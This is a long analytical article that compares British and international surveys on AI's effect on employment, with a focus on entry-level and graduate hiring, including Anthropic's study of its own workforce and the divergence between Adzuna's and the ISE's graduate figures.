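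The remaining difference between the surveys is how they asked their questions, and whom they asked. Morgan Stanley reported separate figures for roles eliminated, roles not backfilled and new hires. An executive who has to supply several percentages will probably enter something above zero for most of them. The panel's executives could simply choose "no impact", and many may have done so when the true effect was small. Yotzov and colleagues report that a typical firm in these panels has about 250 staff. If a firm of that size did not replace one payroll clerk, it lost 0.4% of its jobs, and its finance director might reasonably report no impact. Yet even if every "no impact" firm in Britain had really lost 0.4%, the average loss would rise only to about 0.5%.

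The panel also has better safeguards. Its recruiters sample from all firms with ten or more staff, telephone executives to confirm who they are, and pay them nothing. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys of specialised groups can attract impostors, who made up as many as 80% of respondents in one study they cite. If AlphaWise used paid panels, as market researchers often do, some of its respondents may not have been executives, which could help explain why it found such large job losses and productivity gains.

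The panel is the better guide to the British economy as a whole. Its figures for employment growth have followed the official ones for years, so its members know how many people they employ, but they may not know how many they would have employed without AI.

The panel's question also doesn't separate junior jobs from senior ones, and a tiny overall loss could matter a good deal to beginners. If beginners held 5% of all jobs and the whole 0.14% loss fell on them, they would have lost 2.8% of their jobs. The panel is also dated, because the interviews ended in January 2026, before most of the year's improvements in AI. The researchers planned to ask again between May and July.

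### When the percentages refer to firms

De Lima, Johnston and Malin, writing for the data company S&P Global, reported a British figure of −6 for AI's effect on employment over twelve months. This is the percentage of firms that had added staff because of AI minus the percentage that had cut staff because of it. A result of −6 could mean that 10% of firms added staff and 16% cut staff, regardless of how many jobs each firm added or cut. The figure therefore measures something different from the 6% net loss in Morgan Stanley's second wave.

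If every firm that reported a change had gained or lost 2.5% of its staff, a balance of −6 points would mean a loss of roughly 0.15% of jobs, almost the same as in the Bank of England's panel. To produce Morgan Stanley's 8% loss, each of those firms would have to have changed its staffing by 133%, which is impossible for the ones that cut. Cuts could have been much larger than additions, but they would have to be enormous to produce an 8% loss. The S&P Global result therefore fits the panel far better than it fits Morgan Stanley's survey.

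It does suggest that AI's effect on jobs is getting worse. The company's previous report found a neutral to slightly positive effect worldwide, and the new worldwide balance was −5. British firms said they had cut roles in administration, customer service and finance.

A survey by the British Chambers of Commerce, a business group, was closer to Morgan Stanley's because it asked firms that use AI about the past year. According to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026), 95% of the small and medium-sized firms using AI said it had not affected the size of their workforce, and 86% said job roles had not changed. So surveys that ask AI users about a single year don't always find large job losses. Firm size might explain the difference from Morgan Stanley's results.

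The ONS asks about AI in its Business Insights and Conditions Survey. *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, reports that 4% of AI-using firms in the survey were reducing headcount. Only 23% of all firms surveyed used AI, so that 4% is about one British firm in 100. The post appeared in January 2026, too early to reflect this year's AI models.

### Large firms report more cuts

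Other surveys asked different questions but also found a contrast between small and large companies. De Lima and colleagues found a balance of −8 points for the past year and −13 for the year ahead among large companies worldwide, compared with +3 for the year ahead among small ones. Larger British firms in the Bank of England's panel also expected bigger losses. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that larger companies anticipated cuts because of AI, while smaller ones expected modest gains.

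When a survey only asks whether a firm has cut any jobs, larger firms are more likely to say yes partly because they have more jobs to cut. Suppose every entry-level job has a 1% chance of disappearing because of AI. A firm with five such jobs then has about a 5% chance of losing at least one, and a firm with 100 has a 63% chance, even though the risk to each job is the same. Morgan Stanley's figures by firm size don't have this problem, because they are percentages of jobs.

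There may also be real reasons for the difference. A company with 40 invoice clerks can buy software and manage with 30, but a firm whose only clerk also answers the phone and orders the stationery would still need her if software did a quarter of her work.

### Entry-level jobs: 43% or 8%?

The survey closest to Morgan Stanley's finding on early-career jobs comes from the Work Foundation, a think tank at Lancaster University. The polling company Survation questioned 1,001 senior business leaders in Britain in May 2026. The Work Foundation's *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis* reported that 36% had reduced the number of entry-level jobs open to people aged 16 to 24 in the past twelve months, and 43% said they had invested in AI or automation that had reduced entry-level roles.

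| Size of firm | Reduced entry-level jobs | AI or automation reduced entry-level roles |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 50 staff) | 24% | 24% |
| Medium | 48% | 58% |
| Large (250 or more) | 46% | 60% |
| All | 36% | 43% |

The figure of 58% for medium-sized firms comes from Allwork.Space, a news site about work.

Oddly, more firms blamed AI or automation for a reduction in entry-level roles than reported making one. At least 7% of all the employers, and at least 14% of the large ones, must have said that technology had reduced their entry-level roles without saying that they had reduced entry-level jobs. A supermarket could truthfully answer this way if software replaced ten office juniors while a new branch hired 20 shelf stackers.

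The result may instead reflect how the question was worded. Work Foundation's *First steps* shows that Survation asked leaders to think about recruiting young people and say which of several things their organisation had done in the past twelve months. The item on AI combined two claims, that the firm had invested and that the investment had reduced roles. A leader who had just signed a contract for an AI system might agree without thinking much about the second claim. "Automation" also covers self-service checkouts and warehouse machinery, which were replacing junior staff long before chatbots.

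The Open University's Business Barometer 2026, as reported by Learning News, found that 19% of employers had reduced recruitment into early-career roles. Of those employers, 42% said wider use of AI and the automation of entry-level work had been a factor. That works out to 8% of all employers, less than a fifth of the Work Foundation's 43%.

The samples and definitions differ, so question order can't account for the whole gap. Still, the Open University's approach is better for finding out why hiring fell, because it starts with employers that had reduced it. It would miss a firm that kept its intake at ten but would have hired 15 without AI. The 8% is probably closer to the true share of employers whose junior recruitment has shrunk partly because of AI. The 43% is better read as the share that see AI or automation doing some junior work.

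The Work Foundation itself wrote that "recent hiring weakness should not be attributed to [AI] alone". The Institute of Student Employers (ISE) drew an even milder conclusion from its own survey in early 2026, which it summed up in the title *Entry-level work reshaped not replaced* (2026).

Official statistics can't yet be used to check the survey's findings. In *FOI reference* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, the ONS said it does not track how AI adoption relates to graduate employment. The ONS does publish figures on job adverts, broken down by the minimum experience required.

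### What employers expect next

British executives in the Bank of England's panel expected AI to reduce employment at their own firms by 1.4% over the next three years, ten times the reduction they reported for the previous three. Early in 2025 they had expected a reduction of 0.8%. A 1.4% reduction across the roughly 24 million employees outside the public sector would mean about 340,000 fewer jobs.

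British firms that expected cuts and answered a follow-up question said about two-thirds of that reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Firms expected the largest losses in wholesale and retail (2%) and in hotels and restaurants (1.8%). Many young people get their first jobs in these sectors. If beginners hold 5% of jobs, as in the earlier example, and bear the whole expected loss of 1.4%, they would lose 28% of their jobs. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows that a small overall loss could still be a large one for beginners.

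The accountancy firm Deloitte found more widespread pessimism in autumn 2026. The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026) reported that 52% of British finance chiefs expected to cut headcount because of AI in the next year. The headline is wrong to generalise to British firms. Deloitte surveyed only 66 finance chiefs between 17 September and 1 October, and more than half were from companies in the FTSE 100 and FTSE 250, the indexes of Britain's largest listed companies. About 34 of them expected cuts, and even a random sample of 66 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

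The result also doesn't show how large the cuts would be. A bank that plans to cut 20 of its 50,000 jobs would count towards the 52%. But 67% of the finance chiefs said they had achieved only a quarter of the changes they ultimately expected from AI, so most expected the larger effects to come later.

The consultancy Accenture asked executives about the wider economy. The Star's *Half of UK executives think AI will mean fewer jobs* (2026) reported that almost 40% expected AI to reduce demand for entry-level roles, up from about a fifth two years earlier. The share expecting more demand had fallen from 40% to 15%. Executives know more about their own firms than about other firms, so these figures mainly reflect a change of mood. Mood can still affect hiring, and Accenture warned of a vicious cycle if leaders assume that displacement can't be avoided.

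### Would the jobs have gone anyway?

All of these surveys rely on executives to say what caused a change in jobs, and one job can be lost for several reasons. In April 2025 the government raised employers' National Insurance contributions, a tax on payrolls. Suppose a supermarket chain responds by leaving 20 office jobs empty, and manages without them because it has new AI software. If one survey asked about AI and another asked about the tax, its finance director could truthfully report 20 lost jobs in both, and adding the two results together would give 40.

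The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel has asked firms about the tax. In its results for the three months to November 2025, employment was falling by 4.5% at firms that said they had cut staff because of the tax and growing by about 2.1% at the others. This is some evidence that executives who report cuts are making them. It doesn't prove that they have named the right cause, since a firm that is shrinking for any reason may accept the explanation given in the question.

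Oxford Economics, an economics consultancy, argued that companies were blaming AI for ordinary restructuring. ITPro reported this argument alongside the Morgan Stanley results and quoted the consultancy's view that firms "don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale". A company has a motive to blame AI, because telling shareholders that AI has made workers unnecessary sounds better than admitting that sales are poor or that the company hired too many people.

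The two companies that ITPro named don't fit very well with the idea that AI is a fashionable excuse for job cuts. The software maker Atlassian denied that its cuts had anything to do with AI, and Amazon attributed its redundancies to reducing bureaucracy. Firms may avoid blaming AI to prevent a row with staff, or because it wasn't the cause. De Lima and colleagues also found that 83% of the 1,200 large companies in a worldwide S&P index had fewer staff in January 2026 than a year earlier. Far fewer large firms in their survey blamed AI, so if it is a fashionable excuse, most shrinking companies weren't using it there.

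The best reply to Oxford Economics is that AI's effect on jobs is more likely to show up in hiring than in redundancies. More than half of the roles lost in Morgan Stanley's survey were ones that firms had not backfilled, and executives in the Bank of England's panel expected most future reductions to come from hiring less. Companies don't announce a decision not to replace a trainee, so they need no excuse for it and outsiders see little of it. AI could therefore still be quietly reducing junior hiring. But this reply doesn't defend the 8% figure, because the panel's question also covered unfilled jobs.

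Executives can also undercount AI's effect unintentionally. A finance director may see that the marketing department asked for two juniors this year instead of four, without learning that a chatbot was the reason. If a translation agency loses customers to AI, its owner may blame job cuts on weak sales because the agency itself hasn't adopted AI.

Rebecca Hinds of Glean, which sells AI software to employers, told ITPro that executives were treating early investment in AI tools as a "license to reduce headcount", often before they had shown any real gain in productivity. She suggested shareholder pressure and orders to save money as possible reasons. If she is right, AI is why the jobs disappeared, even if the software can't do the work, whereas in Oxford Economics' view they would have gone anyway. The difference matters to anyone looking for a first job, because a firm that has overestimated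 AI may have to start hiring again.

Deloitte's results give Hinds some support. Only a third of the finance chiefs expected AI to help raise profit margins over the next year, while 52% expected it to reduce headcount. So nearly a fifth, at least, expected to cut staff without expecting better margins. Some of them may have been allowing for redundancy payments and software bills, which come before the savings.

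The large gains reported by executives in Morgan Stanley's survey are a weak defence, because the panel's figure is far smaller. A better defence is that a firm can't always measure first. It can leave a junior post empty for six months to find out whether the remaining staff can cover the work with AI, and advertise the job again if they can't. This carries fairly little risk for the firm, but more for the person who would have been hired that year.

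### The surveys side by side

| Survey | Who answered | When | What the question covered | British result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Executives at firms using AI for a year or more; 935 in all countries | October 2025 | Roles lost and gained because of AI, past year | Net loss of 8% of jobs |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives at about 2,000 firms with ten or more staff | November 2025 to January 2026 | Effect of adopting AI on number of employees, past three years | Loss of 0.14%; 89% reported no impact |
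| ONS, in Bank Underground | Firms using AI | Reported January 2026 | Whether AI had reduced headcount | 4% said yes |
| British Chambers of Commerce, in IT Brief UK | Small and medium-sized firms using AI | Reported March 2026 | Effect of AI on workforce size, past year | 95% reported none |
| De Lima and colleagues | Private-sector firms | Reported 2026 | Whether AI had raised or lowered staff numbers, past year | Balance of −6 points |
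| Accenture, in The Star | Executives | Reported April 2026 | Expected effect of AI on demand for entry-level roles | Almost 40% expected a fall |
| Work Foundation | 1,001 senior business leaders | May 2026 | Changes in recruiting people aged 16 to 24, past year | 36% cut entry-level jobs; 43% said AI or automation had reduced such roles |
| Open University, in Learning News | Employers | 2026 | Whether early-career recruitment fell, then why | 19% reduced it; 8% did so with AI as a factor |
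| Deloitte, in The Straits Times | 66 finance chiefs, mostly at large listed companies | September to October 2026 | Expected effect of AI on headcount | 52% expected cuts |

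## Why would AI cut junior jobs before senior ones?

A firm using AI to save money might cut junior jobs first for four reasons, even though juniors are the cheapest staff on most teams and cutting senior jobs could save more per job. AI may be best at the tasks juniors do. Leaving junior posts empty is the easiest way to shrink. Trainees may no longer repay the cost of training them, and experienced staff may get more out of AI. These arguments are hard to test because leaving posts empty would hurt juniors even at a firm that had never used AI.

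### Routine work that someone checks anyway

Managers usually describe a trainee's task clearly and plan to check the result, which also makes the task well suited to AI. For example, a trainee accountant might match 500 invoices to bank payments, and her supervisor can quickly see whether the totals agree. But a partner who decides whether a client's sales forecast is believable may not find out for years whether she was right.

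The best evidence for this argument comes from American payroll records up to September 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it.

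Employment of experienced workers in the same study was stable. The argument only partly explains this, because a payroll clerk with 20 years' experience also does routine work. Either tasks within an occupation differ a lot by seniority, or firms are cutting jobs mainly by not hiring.

The timing is also disputed. Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, has found that job markets exposed to AI were already getting worse before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story. If Frank is right, chatbots can't have started the decline, though they could have prolonged it.

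### Shrinking without dismissals

Suppose a firm of 100 people fills its higher posts by promotion and recruits only juniors. In a normal year 15 people leave. When someone senior leaves, the promotions that follow eventually leave a junior post empty, so the firm hires 15 juniors. One year, it decides to manage with eight fewer people and hires seven.

| Level | At start | Leave | Promoted out | Arrive | At end |
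|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 40 | 10 | 5 | 7 hired | 32 |
| Middle | 40 | 4 | 1 | 5 promoted | 40 |
| Senior | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 promoted | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 15 | | | 92 |

The team has shrunk by 8%, the number of juniors by 20% and junior hiring by 53%. Nobody has lost a job.

Even if the same 15 departures were spread evenly across the team, the firm in the example would still normally hire 15 juniors and cut that number to seven. The usual explanation for this pattern is that juniors leave most often. That contributes, particularly at firms that recruit at every level, but the example doesn't depend on it.

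If this mechanism is at work, employers should hire less but dismiss few extra workers. The evidence broadly fits, including the large share of roles in Morgan Stanley's survey that employers did not refill. In March 2026, the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the American occupations most exposed to AI, but they found tentative signs of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25, TechInformed reported.

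But the example applies equally to a firm that is shrinking because of a tax rise or poor sales. On its own, it would also predict similar losses for young people in occupations that AI barely affects, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a difference between occupations even after allowing for what was happening to each firm.

### Whether a trainee still pays

Many trainees cost more than they produce at first, and the employer hopes to make the money back later. Suppose a trainee costs £50,000 a year in pay and colleagues' time. She does work worth £30,000 in her first year, £40,000 in her second and £70,000 in each of the next two. After four years, the employer is £10,000 ahead.

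If AI can do half of her early work for almost nothing, the employer gains only £15,000 from her first year and £20,000 from her second, and loses £25,000 over the four years. But if AI helps her do £15,000 more work in each of those first two years, the employer finishes the four years £40,000 ahead. So AI can make trainees a better or worse investment, depending on whether it improves their early work or replaces it.

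The calculation also depends on how long trainees stay. A trainee who leaves after two years has cost her employer £30,000 even without AI, and a competitor gets the profitable years. If training costs are driving the cuts, employers whose trainees leave early should be cutting junior jobs the most.

If the training argument is right, we might also expect starting pay to fall, because some applicants would accept less to get in. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had mainly changed the number of jobs, not pay. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because pay scales and minimum wages limit how far starting salaries can fall.

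### More output from experienced staff

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, says the company now hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* explains that experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude can now do much of that work.

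On this argument, the scarce skill is directing AI and noticing its mistakes. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software and its failures, worked through some of Anthropic's figures in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026). According to Hochstein, the company's engineers and researchers would each need 424 hours to read everything their AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) produce in a week, which has only 168 hours. Somebody has to decide what is worth reading, and experienced people are probably better at that.

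The advantage of long experience may be small, though. Anthropic studied people using its coding tool and found that sessions succeeded more often when users knew more about the subject, but that the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. That fits the preference for mid-level recruits in Morgan Stanley's second wave, since mid-level workers are no longer beginners but needn't be experts.

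A shortage of human attention could also be a reason to hire more people, including juniors who learn to do the checking. Anthropic itself has kept hiring quickly.

### What happened at Anthropic

The most detailed account of these changes inside one company is *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Anthropic's study of its own staff, published on 16 October 2026. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) combined employment records with logs of AI use and measures of output. According to a summary on PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, titled *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), they also used staff surveys, calendars, interviewers' score sheets and conversations with 17 employees.

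Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors' share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In non-technical departments, juniors stayed at about a quarter of both new hires and all staff.

These are shares, and a share can fall while the number of people rises. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, notes that Anthropic tripled in size in a year and that technical staff went from 61% to 56% of the total. That gives a rough estimate of how the number of junior technical employees changed:

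3 × (56 ÷ 61) × (14 ÷ 21) ≈ 1.8

Anthropic therefore probably ended up with about 80% more junior technical staff than before. The estimate is rough because the growth figure covers one year, while the junior shares cover a somewhat longer period.

The number of juniors hired could have fallen sharply or hardly at all. Technical hiring kept growing, but it would have had to triple to keep the number of junior hires the same as their share fell from 27% to 9%. Few British employers are growing as fast as Anthropic. At a firm that hired 100 technical staff in both years, the same change in shares would mean 18 fewer junior hires.

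There are good reasons to think AI contributed. PyTorchKR reports that the teams that used Claude most began talking in January 2026 about needing fewer juniors. By April, engineering and research teams were giving junior posts lower priority. In a survey that month, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software teams said AI had led them to cut back on hiring. Most managers said they were looking for different skills.

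The junior share hardly changed in non-technical departments, so a company-wide policy is unlikely to have caused the fall in technical ones. Something else particular to technical hiring still could have. For example, as a company becomes better known, experienced engineers who once turned it down may start applying. Sales staff and contract teams in the non-technical departments also produced more per person with AI, so higher productivity doesn't reduce the junior share everywhere.

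Interviewers now mention autonomy and judgement more often in their score sheets, relative to technical expertise. This could be a reason for the drop in junior hiring or a result of it, since interviewers probably discuss judgement more when they assess senior candidates.

Anthropic is in some ways a poor "leading indicator" for the rest of the economy, though Wilmers and colleagues suggest it could be one. Its staff make the product they are using, and *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them described constant pressure to use Claude for everything. By August, Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. A supermarket's head office has less AI and less work that suits it.

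Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Bot Mutiny, Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that the report took the perspective of a company seeking investors and that no outside auditor had assessed it. A motive to impress investors gives more reason to doubt the productivity figures than the hiring figures, because a shortage of junior recruits is not an obvious selling point, although it does help a company whose message is that AI can replace labour.

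McCrory, who co-wrote the study, is more cautious about the wider economy. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in July that Anthropic's research had so far shown no significant effect of AI on the American labour market.

### Cheaper work can mean more work

If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and firms may need as many people as before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of this argument in May 2026, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". A month later he warned that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

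Amodei's hopeful version requires a lot of extra demand. If a person only does a tenth of each task, a firm needs ten times as many tasks to keep everyone busy. Companies might buy far more legal advice if it became cheap enough, but they won't buy ten times as much payroll processing, because they only need to pay each employee once a month.

Past technologies did create demand on a large scale. Morgan Stanley's economists concluded that each of five waves of innovation in the United States displaced some workers but ultimately complemented employment. During the Industrial Revolution, American manufacturing and construction jobs more than doubled between 1820 and 1860. Growth over four decades would have been little help to an artisan's apprentice who lost work in 1825, however, and the bank's economists don't rule out that AI could break the pattern.

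More demand also doesn't determine who gets the work. At Anthropic, demand was strong enough for technical hiring to grow even as engineers' code output rose about fivefold in a few months, but the junior share still fell.

Another objection is that beginners may gain the most from AI. A new recruit can ask a chatbot questions she would be embarrassed to ask a colleague, and her first drafts may come closer to an experienced person's. If so, firms could get useful work from lower-paid staff sooner, as in the version of the training example where the employer finishes £40,000 ahead. But this would lead to more junior jobs only if firms had enough work for them. Otherwise, a firm might hire one trainee assisted by AI instead of two trainees.

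### Law firms are still hiring

Morgan Stanley observed in April 2026 that law firms were still hiring junior associates "in large numbers", although they were widely using AI for the traditional work of junior lawyers, such as drafting, reviewing documents and research. AI is good at this work, so junior jobs in law should have fallen early if routine tasks were all that mattered. Morgan Stanley's explanation was that people still have to interpret, negotiate and do the final review.

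The bank gave no hiring figures, and a company can hire large numbers of people but still fewer than last year. Big law firms commonly choose their recruits about two years before they start, so many of the juniors arriving in spring 2026 would have received their offers in 2024, when AI was much weaker.

Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, predicted in November 2026 that AI may lead to a smaller, better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges who supervise it (Hilborne, 2026, *Sales*). He wants future lawyers to train without AI so that they can supervise it. Richard Susskind, a professor who has long written about technology and the law, doubts that this supervision will protect lawyers. He thinks they are wrong to rely on the need for human judgement, because AI will take on most of their role (Rose, 2026, *Susskind*).

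Both are predictions, and neither refutes what Morgan Stanley found. But if Susskind is right, senior staff have only a temporary advantage, and AI will later affect their jobs too.

### What banks say about junior analysts

Banks are cutting their junior analyst classes by as much as two-thirds, Debasish Patnaik of the consultancy McKinsey told Bloomberg in a story carried by Fortune (Short, 2026, *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold*). That figure describes the largest cut, so it could be true of only one bank. Patnaik leads McKinsey's AI consulting arm, which has an interest in how banks use AI. He also said that banks draw about 62% of their AI talent from the same junior classes, and he doesn't expect them to stop recruiting graduates.

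Bank of America, by contrast, was taking 2,000 summer interns and 2,000 full-time recruits while trying to keep its headcount flat. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, expects AI to eliminate jobs but also said companies may use it "to cover up the fact that they should never have hired those people".

Bill Borden, Microsoft's head of financial services, said in London that AI would eliminate much of junior bankers' repetitive work, such as reviewing data and preparing presentations. For Borden, the important question is "what higher-value work can that analyst do" (Koopman, 2026, *Microsoft boss says AI will reshape banking jobs*). Microsoft sells AI to banks, so it has good reason to describe the change this way.

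British banks have announced job cuts by type of work rather than by seniority. Barclays said in October 2026 that it would cut 5,000 jobs, about 5% of its workforce, with around 60% of them in support functions and some among software developers. Standard Chartered plans to cut almost 8,000 back-office jobs by 2030. Support departments employ people of every age, so these plans suggest that the kind of work matters at least as much as seniority. However, they might not show whether the banks are also hiring fewer graduates.

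### Who becomes senior?

As Patnaik put it, junior analysts later become managing directors, and banks can't simply hire people with senior judgement from elsewhere. Andrew Bailey's warning about the talent pipeline reflects the same concern. An August 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog cites Friebel and colleagues, who argue that workforces are losing their wide base of junior staff.

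In a normal year, the invented team of 100 promotes five of its 40 juniors, or one in eight. If it hires seven juniors a year instead of 15, and a quarter of its juniors still leave each year, it will have only about 16 after five years. To fill the same five posts, it will then have to promote nearly a third of them each year, many with much less experience than their predecessors had.

One firm can avoid this shortage by recruiting experienced people from competitors, which gives each firm a reason to leave the training to others. This can't work for the industry as a whole. In the training example, the employer that pays for the first two years may not be the one that benefits from the next two. A firm that stopped hiring juniors today might also save money for several years before it struggled to fill a senior post.

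Juniors who do get jobs may also learn less. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that employees were asking Claude questions they used to ask colleagues, and some reported fewer chances to mentor. Bankers generally accept that analysts learn the business by building valuation models and presentations, which AI can now do. Lord Sales's answer, training people without AI, would still give juniors that practice but make them more expensive, because they would do by hand what software could do for almost nothing.

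The shortage might never arrive if AI learns to do senior work in the time it takes to train a person. An employer who expects that has little reason to train anyone, but if the employer is wrong, replacing the people it didn't train will take years. Anthropic has given its staff shares, moved people out of threatened roles and set up a system to spot jobs at risk. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that none of this directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring: "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with."

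## Is graduate recruitment in Britain falling?

Large British employers hired 8% fewer graduates in 2025 and about the same number in 2026, but online adverts for graduate jobs fell by almost half in the year to July 2026. The hiring figures come from the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), whose members mostly recruit through formal schemes. The advert figures come from Adzuna, a website that collects job adverts from other sites. Many graduates find work that neither count includes, and official figures on what graduates do after university had worsened only slightly by the end of 2025.

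### Two measures that disagree

Adzuna counted 8,383 graduate vacancies in July 2026, a record low, according to The Global Recruiter's *Graduate Vacancies Hit Low in Adzuna Report* (2026). The count peaked at over 55,000 in mid-2017. By September 2026 it had fallen to 7,826, 43% lower than a year earlier.

ISE (2026) reported on 14 October that graduate jobs had "stabilised". Its members' graduate hiring had fallen by 8% the year before (Tyler, 2025). Members had forecast another fall of 7% for 2025/26, mostly because a few large employers planned sharp cuts, so a stable year was better than they expected. The higher education news site Wonkhe ran the headline *A slightly better outlook for graduate jobs* (2026).

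When graduate hiring holds steady after a bad year, there are still fewer jobs than before. Even if members had hired 4% more graduates in 2026 than in 2025, for example, they would have hired about 4% fewer than in 2024.

### What Adzuna counts

Adzuna uses the job title, description and other details to flag an advert as a graduate vacancy if it is aimed at graduates or asks for a degree. David Kernohan, Wonkhe's deputy editor, explained this method in *Are graduates facing the worst jobs market on record?* and pointed out that 8,383 is a daily average. It is roughly the number of graduate jobs listed on the site on a typical day in July, not the total that employers advertised during the month.

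A daily average of job adverts depends on how long each advert stays online. If employers post 300 graduate jobs a day and leave each advert up for 50 days, Adzuna would find 15,000 on an average day. If employers start closing adverts after 28 days because they already have enough applicants, the average falls by 44% to 8,400, even though they are offering just as many jobs.

In August, the ISE's joint chief executive, Stephen Isherwood, replied to Adzuna (ISE, 2026). He called the 45% fall in adverts "clearly concerning" but warned against treating adverts as a count of jobs or hires. Employers might advertise less because they get so many applications, or might approach candidates directly on sites such as LinkedIn instead.

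These are good reasons not to read the fall in advertising as a 45% loss of jobs, but they explain why advertising is low better than why it dropped suddenly. ISE members received 140 applications per graduate job in 2025 and 141 in 2026. If high application numbers were the main reason employers advertised less, most of the drop should have come earlier.

Kernohan objected that the count leaves out many of the jobs graduates do. In tax and education records for 2023–24, hospitals and primary schools were the two industries employing the most graduates a year after university. In July 2026, Adzuna had 16,389 adverts for hospital nursing and 187,672 for teaching, only 484 of which were for senior teachers. People can enter both professions without a degree, so an advert may not mention one.

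The teaching figure looks too high, at almost a quarter of all the vacancies Adzuna reported for that month. It may be a monthly total or include the same job several times. But even a tenth of it would be more than twice the official-looking graduate count. Adding these professions wouldn't necessarily improve the trend, because although teaching adverts grew over the year, healthcare and nursing adverts fell by at least a quarter.

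The salaries are also odd. The Global Recruiter gives these figures for July:

| Adverts | Number | Change in a year | Average salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 791,490 | −9.6% | Not given |
| Entry-level | 192,864 | −8.1% | £38,162 |
| Graduate | 8,383 | −45.6% | £25,815 |

The average of £25,815 is far below what large graduate schemes pay. China Daily reported that the ISE's median graduate starting salary was £33,000 in 2025. Adzuna's graduate adverts and the ISE's schemes therefore seem to cover largely different jobs. The entry-level average of £38,162 is surprisingly high for beginners, which suggests that this category includes jobs that require some experience.

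### What the adverts still show

Graduate adverts fell almost five times as fast as adverts in general. Their share of all vacancies on Adzuna dropped from about 1.8% in July 2025 to 1.1% a year later, so a weak job market can't fully explain the drop. Employers were either offering fewer graduate jobs, finding candidates in other ways or describing the jobs differently.

Changes in the wording of adverts would be hard to detect. Graduate adverts fell by about 7,000 over the year. If all 7,000 were still being posted but no longer asked for a degree, they would have raised the entry-level count by less than 4%, which other changes could easily hide.

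The long decline in graduate job adverts is weak evidence about AI because it began more than five years before ChatGPT appeared. It also overstates the decline in graduate jobs as a whole, since adverts have fallen by about 85% since 2017 and the fall in graduates' professional jobs has been far smaller. Adzuna's series is best read as a warning about the jobs that employers openly advertise to graduates.

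### What the ISE counts

The ISE asks employers how many people they hired, which is closer to what a job seeker wants to know. Its 2026 survey covered 155 employers and 31,577 hires and work experience placements. But these employers are unusual. *Three key trends in graduate recruitment this year* (Tyler, 2025) notes that the ISE represents larger employers with formal training programmes, and that many graduates go into less structured jobs.

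Members' schemes are a small part of the market. They had just under 17,000 graduate vacancies in 2024, according to The Global Recruiter's *New record for graduate job applications*. Isherwood has said that over 300,000 students graduate each year, about 18 for each of these vacancies.

Adzuna and the ISE had already disagreed in 2025. Adzuna and Indeed, another job site, reported that graduate vacancies were down by around a third. *Have graduate jobs really nose-dived?* (Isherwood, 2025) responded with a quick survey of 69 ISE members, whose graduate vacancies were down 7%. The full survey that autumn found a similar fall of 8%, but the quick survey's other figures had been too high. It showed school-leaver vacancies up 23% and the student market up 1% overall, while the full survey found an 8% rise for school leavers and a 5% fall overall.

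Isherwood also cited an 8% annual rise in adverts on the job boards of nearly 90 university careers services. So even counts of adverts can move in opposite directions, depending on where the adverts appear.

Both the Adzuna and ISE results for 2026 could be right if smaller employers made most of the cuts. Suppose large employers fill 20,000 places using only a few hundred adverts, and small firms post 15,000 adverts for one job each. If the small firms halve their recruitment and the large employers keep theirs the same, adverts fall by almost 50% and jobs fall by 21%.

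If the fall in adverts were mainly among small firms, AI would be a less likely explanation, since small firms report fewer AI job cuts than large ones do. This is only a possibility, because Adzuna's published totals don't separate employers by size. Timing may also matter, since large schemes often settle their intake months before recruits start. A drop in adverts over the summer of 2026 might therefore not appear in the ISE's figures until 2027.

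High Fliers Research, which follows recruitment at well-known graduate employers, gives a gloomier picture than the ISE. HRreview's *Graduate jobs fall sharply as hiring hits lowest level in 13 years* reported that High Fliers found a median starting salary of £35,000, which employers did not expect to raise in 2026. Martin Birchall, managing director of High Fliers, described three years of reduced hiring.

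By contrast, ISE members' cut to graduate hiring in 2025 was their first since the pandemic, according to Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back*. The most famous employers may have started cutting earlier. The two results also measure different things, since several modest falls can bring hiring to its lowest level in 13 years. For example, three successive cuts of 8% would reduce an intake by 22%.

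### More applications for each job

ISE members received an average of 38 applications per graduate job in 2002/03, 86 in 2022/23 and 141 in 2026. These figures depend at least as much on how many applications each person submits as on the number of jobs, though news stories often treat them as a sign that jobs are disappearing.

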